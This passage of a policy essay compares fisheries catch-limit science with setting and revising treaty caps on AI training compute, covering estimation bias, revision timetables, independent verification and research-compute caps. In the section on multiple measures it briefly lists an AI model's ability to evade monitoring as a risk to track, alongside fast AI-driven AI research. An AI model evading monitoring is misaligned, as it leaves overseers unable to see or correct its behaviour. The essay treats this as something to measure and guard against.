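where B is the size of the stock and q is a constant. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in step with the stock. If β is 0.3, an illustrative value, an 80 per cent fall in the stock lowers the catch rate by only 38 per cent. An assessor who assumed that β was 1 would then think the stock was three times its real size.

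Better equipment also kept catch rates up. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* attributes the sharp drop in stock estimates between 1987 and 1989 partly to a re-evaluation of the research surveys and partly to declining confidence in catch rates as the fleet's technology changed. An hour of trawling caught more fish than before, so assessors who counted hours without adjusting for this made the same mistake as a regulator who counts unadjusted FLOP.

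*Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* (2005) questions whether catch rates were the main problem. It argues that researchers haven't checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the available data, and re-estimates the stock from research surveys alone. The surveys could also be misread. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) examined the claim that the cod had died of natural causes. Assessors had reached that conclusion by treating the survey errors for different ages as independent. But a trawl that hits a dense shoal can catch too many cod of several ages at once, so agreement between ages is weaker evidence than it seems.

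The scores and compute figures of released models resemble commercial catch rates, because they come from the industry that the limit restricts. Reference training runs are more like a research survey, because the technical body designs them itself. However, comparisons that share the same flawed test text or the same badly tuned reference recipe would all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement would prove little.

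### When errors keep pointing the same way

Fisheries scientists have a standard check for estimates that are repeatedly too high or too low. They delete the latest year of data, run the assessment again, and note its estimate for what is now the final year. They then compare this with the full assessment's estimate for the same year, which benefits from later data. After repeating this with two years deleted, then three, and so on, they average the proportional differences:

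ρ = average of (estimate from shortened data − estimate from full data) / (estimate from full data)

The result is called Mohn's rho (ρ), after the Canadian fisheries scientist Robert Mohn. Random errors tend to cancel, so a ρ far from zero indicates retrospective bias. If ρ is 0.25, the final-year estimates have typically been 25 per cent too high, and managers may divide the newest estimate by 1.25.

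A technical body could do the same for A. Suppose its method gives multipliers of 3, 9 and 27 for three successive years when it uses only the data available at the time, but 4, 11 and 36 with today's data. The original estimates are 25, 18 and 25 per cent lower than the revised ones, so ρ, the average difference, is −0.23. If the newest estimate is 81, dividing it by 1 + ρ, or 0.77, raises it to about 105, and the cap falls from 1.2 × 10^22 to 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

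We should expect ρ to be negative while developers keep their methods secret, because late evidence mostly reveals gains that outsiders had missed. A margin based on σ doesn't correct for this bias, because it assumes that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Correcting the estimate with ρ does address it, but assumes that the bias will stay the same size, and a new reporting rule could shrink it within a year.

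### Have catch limits worked?

*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), by Ray Hilborn and colleagues, compiles trends for scientifically assessed fish stocks that supply half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks are growing and have reached the proposed targets. Hilborn and colleagues also found that regions with less developed management have three times the harvest rate and half the abundance of the assessed stocks.

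*Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) questions the estimates behind that kind of result. For 230 fisheries, it compares the stock size estimated at the time with later estimates for the same year. The earlier figures were generally too high for stocks that were overfished, had low commercial value or lived in warming waters. Unlike Mohn's rho, this comparison includes changes in the assessment method as well as new data.

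In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary on the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) stress that the original estimates were more or less accurate for sustainably fished stocks, but that reported recoveries of overfished stocks were often wrong. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because assessed stocks can be doing well on average while assessors are too optimistic about the ones in trouble. But Hilborn's averages also come from assessments, so some of the reported recovery may be an artefact of the assessments.

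Part of Edgar's pattern could come from classing stocks as overfished based on their newest estimates. Those estimates usually draw on better information than older ones, but they can still be wrong. The overfished group will therefore include some stocks whose newest estimate is low by mistake, and their older estimates will look too high by comparison.

If the pattern is mostly real, a good average record offers only weak reassurance. For a training cap, the equivalent danger is that estimates of A are accurate while methods improve steadily but too low when methods improve fastest. A body checking its past estimates should therefore look at periods of rapid progress separately.

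### Trying out a rule in simulation

Before adopting a harvest control rule, fisheries managers can test candidate rules by management strategy evaluation. Scientists write an operating model, a simulated fish population whose true size they know. The computer generates imperfect survey and catch data from it, runs an assessment on those data, applies a candidate rule and removes the resulting catch from the simulated population. It repeats this over simulated decades and under many assumptions. The scientists can then see how often each rule leads to overfishing and how much it reduces the catch.

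*Accounting for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Using Management Strategy Evaluation* (McGilliard, 2014) applied this approach to P* margins. ICCAT, the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, has considered using similar simulations to test its advice in cases where assumptions about a population's structure are wrong.

Fishing crews like stable limits, and Deroba (2009) simulated rules that let the target catch change by at most 15 per cent a year. Catches varied little, but the stock often fell to low levels. A training cap under the same restriction would fall far too slowly. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, two yearly cuts of 15 per cent would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 7.2 × 10^23, and a developer at the limit could reach 6.5 times the permitted effective compute. US fisheries guidelines allow a safer compromise, in which a council may phase in a change over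 up to three years as long as the catch limit doesn't exceed the overfishing limit in any of them.

A cap can be tested very simply without a computer. In the table below, the body's information is nine months old. The body assumes 3-fold yearly gains to bring its estimate up to date and multiplies the cap by 0.62 as a margin. Each entry gives the highest effective compute a developer could reach, relative to the limit, if any change in the rate of progress comes at the worst moment. The calculation leaves out random errors.

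| Simulated course of progress | Yearly revisions | Quarterly revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 3-fold gains | 1.9× | 0.8× |
| Gains speed up from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | 15× | 2.7× |
| One hidden 7.2-fold jump, otherwise 3-fold gains | 13× | 5.9× |

Even with steady gains, progress uses up the margin in about five months, so a cap revised yearly ends up too high. When gains speed up, more frequent revisions help far more than a stricter P*. Even at P* = 0.10, yearly revisions would allow a 10-fold overshoot. The Pacific council revises its limits only every two years, which would be much too slow for training caps, but its rule for changes between revisions might be worth copying. The council can lower the limit for an overfished species, but it cannot raise a limit in response to a better assessment.

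A proper evaluation would add random errors, evasion and developers who change what they report in response to the rule. Shertzer and colleagues warn that such simulations are hard to program, check, explain and update. They are only as good as the operating model. Fisheries scientists know roughly how fast fish grow and breed, but nobody has a tested model of how fast training methods improve. Running the simulations before signing an agreement could still show which rules fail under plausible conditions.

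### Where the comparison fails

Officials can weigh fish at the dock. From 2011 to 2024, catches exceeded the Pacific council's annual limits in only six of about 570 cases, although many of those limits were well above what boats tried to catch. A training run produces nothing comparable for officials to weigh, so without inspectors, compliance is as uncertain as the limit.

A recalibrated cap also gives developers a reason to hide their gains, whereas fish don't react to a harvest control rule. Assessors misjudged the cod stock because the fish gathered together, but the cod would have done so under any rule.

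The west coast scientists could calculate σ from decades of repeated assessments. A new technical body would have no such record, so it would have to guess σ at first. But it would have the advantage of being able to retrain an old recipe, whereas fisheries scientists can't go back and take new samples from the ocean as it was in 1985.

An overfished stock can often recover if managers cut the catch in time. In June 2026 the Pacific council removed the rebuilding plans for California quillback and yelloweye rockfish because both stocks had recovered. Lowering a cap on AI training can't undo an overshoot in this way.

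Fishing crews can also accept cuts more easily because they can hope for a higher limit once the stock recovers. Training methods stay known once discovered, so A does not naturally tend to fall. Every revision will therefore lower the cap unless the parties raise K or the body finds that it had overestimated A.

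## Could the estimates be fast and credible enough to bind states?

Whenever the technical body lowers a cap, some state's developers will be disadvantaged, and that state will ask for proof. The body must at least prove that training methods have improved since the last revision, so the cap should fall. It may also have to prove how much they improved, or when the improvement began. Current estimation methods support the direction of a revision much better than its size or date.

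### Direction, size and date

To show that methods have improved, the body only has to show that A has risen. The central estimates of yearly gains described so far run from about 1.1-fold to 57-fold, so nearly all of them indicate improvement. If the body's estimate for a year is a 3-fold gain, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in natural logarithms, the chance that methods didn't improve is about 1 in 1,000.

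Better methods don't by themselves justify lowering a limit. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only the maximum rate at which a threshold must fall to keep the risk constant. If society gets better at defending itself against misuse, officials could lower the threshold more slowly, leave it alone or even raise it. Under a recalibrated cap, the parties settle that question when they choose K, so a state that wants credit for better defences should argue for a higher K rather than a lower A.

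The size of the gain is much harder to prove. Even carefully selected public estimates leave the cap uncertain by a factor of about 65 after two years. Reference training runs provide better evidence, but they let the body demonstrate only a minimum for A, not a maximum. If a developer's recipe matches the full-size reference run with 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, then A is at least 3, and a state will find that harder to dispute than a regression. If no recipe matches it, somebody may still have a better one that the body hasn't seen. A treaty could cut the cap automatically by the demonstrated minimum factor and require a vote for any further cut.

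The treaty could also lower the cap by default each year, unless the body found that gains had been smaller than the default assumed. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds that officials update from thresholds that change according to a rule, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If the default were to divide the cap by 1.5 each year, close to the slow rates of progress found in small retraining experiments, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. If methods had really improved 3-fold a year, a developer training at the lowered cap would reach 4 times the effective compute originally permitted, compared with 9 times if the cap had stayed the same.

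Present methods are weakest at dating a change. The fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham dates the bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026, but the capability indices show no break then. Techkoll reports that on 5 December, ten months after the bend, METR's researchers were still offering a hypothesis for the mismatch. The date also depends on which companies' models an analyst includes, since nostalgebraist found that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times.

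A body that measures A regularly needs to know how efficient methods are now, but rarely needs to know when they became that efficient. The date matters mainly when someone has to justify an emergency revision before the next scheduled measurement.

### A backward test, 2023 to 2025

Suppose an agreement had begun at the end of 2022 with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the body had revised the cap at the end of each of the next three years using only the information available at the time.

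At the end of 2023, no well-known rate had been published for language models. The two studies of image recognition described earlier implied gains of 1.7-fold and 2.9-fold a year, which would have given caps of 5.8 × 10^23 and 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The body could also have estimated the rate itself. The scaling-law study that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 used data up to 2023, so a similar analysis was possible by then, and that analysis gives a gain of 2.7-fold a year.

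The Rosetta Stone method, which puts different benchmarks on one scale, needs model families to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. It uses three families, two of which Meta had released by the end of 2023. The estimate from those two alone is about 4.5-fold a year, assuming that the quality of methods rose as fast as it did in the full data. Adding the third family, released in 2024, raises the estimate to 6-fold.

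MIRI's catch-up analysis draws lines through successive record-setting models from March 2023 onward. It needs a couple of years of data, so the table uses it only for 2025. Each cap applies the rate known at the time to the whole period since 2022.

| Method | Cap at end of 2023 (FLOP) | Cap at end of 2024 (FLOP) | Cap at end of 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law with a time trend (2.7-fold) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^22 |
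| Benchmark scale (4.5-fold, then 6-fold) | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Lines through the cheapest models, median (16-fold) | – | – | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| Lines through the cheapest models, weighted average (57-fold) | – | – | 5.4 × 10^18 |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of 1.7 at the end of 2023, 4.9 a year later and about 9,400 at the end of 2025. The last cap in the table would let a developer use one H100 chip for an hour and a half. Some of the widening comes from compounding, but most comes from the new method. The body's estimates would have looked most certain when it had the fewest methods to compare.

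The test also shows that changing the method could lower the cap abruptly. Suppose the body had used the scaling law in 2023 and 2024, then switched to the benchmark scale in 2025. If it applied the 6-fold rate to all three years, the cap would fall 30-fold in one revision, from 1.4 × 10^23 to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. If it applied the new rate only to 2025, the cap would fall 6-fold, to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The larger cut is the consistent one, because the new method implies that the earlier caps were also too high. But a government would probably refuse to accept a 30-fold cut that resulted from a change in statistical method.

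Nobody knows the true A for those years, so the test can show that the methods disagree but not which was right. A real body could do better by publishing a forecast with every cap, for example of the least compute that anyone will need to match the reference run a year later. Epoch AI similarly tests trend curves by how well they predict held-out data. After several years, the parties would have a record of which methods forecast well.

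### A yearly timetable

The table gives one possible timetable for an annual revision. The 12 weeks for reference runs come from the 1,000-chip programme priced earlier, and the other durations are guesses. Developers report their current methods on the first day. The last two columns show how much methods improve between that day and the end of each stage.

| Stage | Weeks | Drift so far, 3-fold gains | Drift so far, 10-fold gains |
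|---|---|---|---|
| Data call: developers report runs and submit recipes | 6 | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Reference runs | 12 | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| Analysis | 4 | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| Replication of the decisive runs by a second team | 8 | 1.9× | 3.8× |
| Objections and publication | 4 | 2.1× | 4.5× |

The cap is about eight months out of date when it takes effect. Just before the next one replaces it a year later, a developer at the cap can reach 6.2 times the permitted effective compute with 3-fold annual gains, or 45 times with 10-fold annual gains.

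Most of the delay is avoidable. If developers reported continuously, the data call could take a week. Two teams with 3,000 chips each could finish their reference runs in parallel in about four weeks. With one week for analysis, two to reconcile the results and two for objections, the process would take ten weeks. If the body repeated it every quarter, the worst overshoot would be 1.6 times with 3-fold gains and 2.8 times with 10-fold gains. At the prices used earlier, the chips would cost about $20 million a year once the results for the reference recipe were on file.

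Heim and Koessler recommend that officials check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating, and more often if efficiency gains speed up. The fast timetable comes close to that, but it is too slow for emergency changes under MIRI's example agreement. Those changes lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve them, so the two governments would have to decide before the reference runs had finished.

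### Convincing a state that dislikes the figure

The body should fix its method before it sees any data, down to the test weights, the tuning budget and the treatment of outliers. Otherwise an unhappy government can ask why the body chose the version that hurt that government's companies. In MIRI's catch-up analysis, leaving out one line cut the average gain from 57-fold to about 25-fold. dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress using only public models, only the largest models or only the Opus family, and each version suggests a somewhat different trend. An analyst can defend any of these choices, so the parties have to make them in advance.

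Two teams should then measure A independently, perhaps each nominated by a rival group of states. If each team's error in ln A has a standard deviation of 0.35 and the errors are independent, their results should differ by less than a factor of 2.6 in 95 per cent of cases. A bigger gap suggests a mistake. Otherwise the body can average the two logarithms, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.25. It shouldn't automatically use the higher estimate, which gives the stricter cap, because the higher of two equally good estimates is typically about 1.2 times the true multiplier.

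Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. The treaty would need a similar rule to keep team members independent of the companies that a new cap affects, and of governments that could cut off a team's funding.

Only part of the work can be done with open code. Anthropic, for example, shows evaluators some compute and training information that it withholds from the public. Letting evaluators see this information privately may be enough for a company's own customers. But METR's autumn assessment rested largely on redacted evidence, and a foreign government that stood to lose from a figure based on such evidence would have little reason to trust it.

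The body can still publish the reference recipe, its training data where the law allows, and all the analysis code. Any state with about 1,000 chips could then repeat the full-size reference run in a month. The newer recipe would stay secret, but inspectors from several states could count the operations in its training run and watch the same sealed test being run on both finished models.

To keep the test credible, the body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the runs begin, so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had changed them. It could release the questions after each revision and draw new ones to the same specification, because it can run the stored reference model on the new questions too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that auditors also read the training code and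 data for signs of gaming, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities a developer has hidden.

Finally, the treaty needs a rule for revising past figures, since the backward test suggests that large revisions are likely. Under a sensible rule, the body would recalculate A from the reference year every time and apply the result only to future training. A developer who obeyed last year's cap would not have broken the law, even if the body later found that cap too high. The cap should also rise if the body finds it had overestimated A.

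An objection shouldn't suspend the new cap, or governments could object simply to gain time. Each month of delay gives developers about 10 per cent more effective compute if annual gains are 3-fold, and 21 per cent more if they are 10-fold.

### Is effective compute ready for use in law?

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation for the time being. Researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to use, when in a model's development to apply it, or which prompting techniques to allow. A developer can work out a model's training FLOP in advance but learns its effective compute only after training. Regulators also lack the access and expertise that companies have. Heim and Koessler still called the measure highly promising and thought it might one day become something like GDP per capita for AI.

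They would use physical compute as a first filter. Models above a threshold would get closer scrutiny, and tests of their capabilities would help determine which safeguards to require. A filter can tolerate large errors because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some extra paperwork and testing, whereas a cap would stop the developer from training the model.

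A supporter of recalibration can answer that a fixed cap also relies on an estimate of A, namely that it is still 1, which is almost certainly wrong after a year. Recalibration also avoids one of the critics' objections, since developers still count ordinary FLOP in advance and only the technical body has to estimate A. The disagreement about what to measure remains, which is a good reason to base automatic cuts on a demonstrated minimum rather than on the body's best guess.

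Their advice to count only pretraining compute is out of date. They gave it because later training usually used about 1 per cent as much compute, and they didn't expect it to move a model ahead by several generations. Reasoning models have since gained a great deal from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that policies based on compute rely on an increasingly unreliable proxy but still have advantages that many alternatives lack.

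### Low caps and research controls

The team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather set a low cap and restrict research than depend on a steady supply of estimates. They explain that scaling laws are of little use for forecasting the whole field while methods and data improve quickly. Solid predictions might become possible if a halt effectively stopped those improvements. Research controls would thus make A easier to estimate as well as slower to change. If they cut yearly gains from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the drift during the 34-week timetable would fall from 2.1-fold to 1.3-fold.

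The main difficulty is enforcement. Inspectors can notice a large training run more easily than a few researchers testing an idea on a small cluster. MIRI's team concedes that research restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems capable of doing AI research became widespread. In that case A could rise undetected, and the buffer in a low cap would gradually disappear. A low cap also has an immediate drawback. The team accepts that setting the threshold too low would forgo a huge amount of value, and some governments might refuse to sign for that reason.

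### Several measures at once

Kaplan argues that a complete system for pacing AI has to make up for what pretraining loss leaves out. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, which adds to Kaplan's worry about pushing developers towards that kind of training.

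Using more measures gives a fuller picture, but a binding cap also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each of the four measures gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of reviews and detects 80 per cent of real accelerations, and that their errors are independent. If the body must lower the cap after any one alarm, about 19 per cent of reviews will produce a false alarm. If all four measures must agree, the body will catch only 41 per cent of real accelerations. Governments would also bargain over the rule, each favouring the measures on which its own companies looked least advanced.

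Kaplan's measures may therefore be better suited to decisions that need judgement than to a formula for A. For instance, if two or more of them moved sharply, the body could start a round of reference runs early, and those runs would determine the new cap.

### Progress that nobody may use

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to limiting individual models at all. While such a limit holds, researchers keep discovering better methods that they can't yet use at full scale. If another country stole those methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's related concern that companies under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

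This problem grows when recalibration works. After three years of 3-fold annual gains, an accurate cap has fallen from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and models at the limit are no more capable than at the start. A state that then left the agreement and trained with 10^24 FLOP would immediately reach 27 times the permitted effective compute. Under a fixed cap, developers would have reached that level gradually and in view of the inspectors.

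Stein-Perlman would instead cap the compute that companies use for research, as Larsen and Dean propose. Companies would log all their computation and classify it by purpose, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check them. In an illustrative disclosure, research and development that makes models more capable uses 64 per cent of a company's compute before the policy and 19 per cent afterwards. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own successors. They think stronger auditing could keep the error in the figures to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat.

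Such a cap has the large advantage of needing no estimate of A. But Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI stores up potential for faster progress later. A cap on research compute does this too, because companies keep their chips and could switch them back to research, causing a burst of progress. Larsen and colleagues also argue that stored-up progress makes a policy harmful only if the later burst outweighs the time gained, and that the burst may never come if governments lift the limits gradually.

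A percentage cap also loosens as companies grow. If a company's total compute triples, 15 per cent of the new total equals 45 per cent of the old one. To prevent this, the parties would need to set the cap as an absolute amount or keep lowering the percentage. Either way, they would have to know how much compute researchers need to discover new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the FLOP used to develop each. A technical body could keep such a catalogue up to date.

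Governments would also argue about what counts as research on capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave no room for extra safety research or for serving customers.

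The two kinds of cap can work together, because slower research means slower growth in A and less drift between revisions. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining the research cap with a rule that companies may use only older or less capable models for AI research. They expect the cap to slow progress at once and the rule to help more in the long run.
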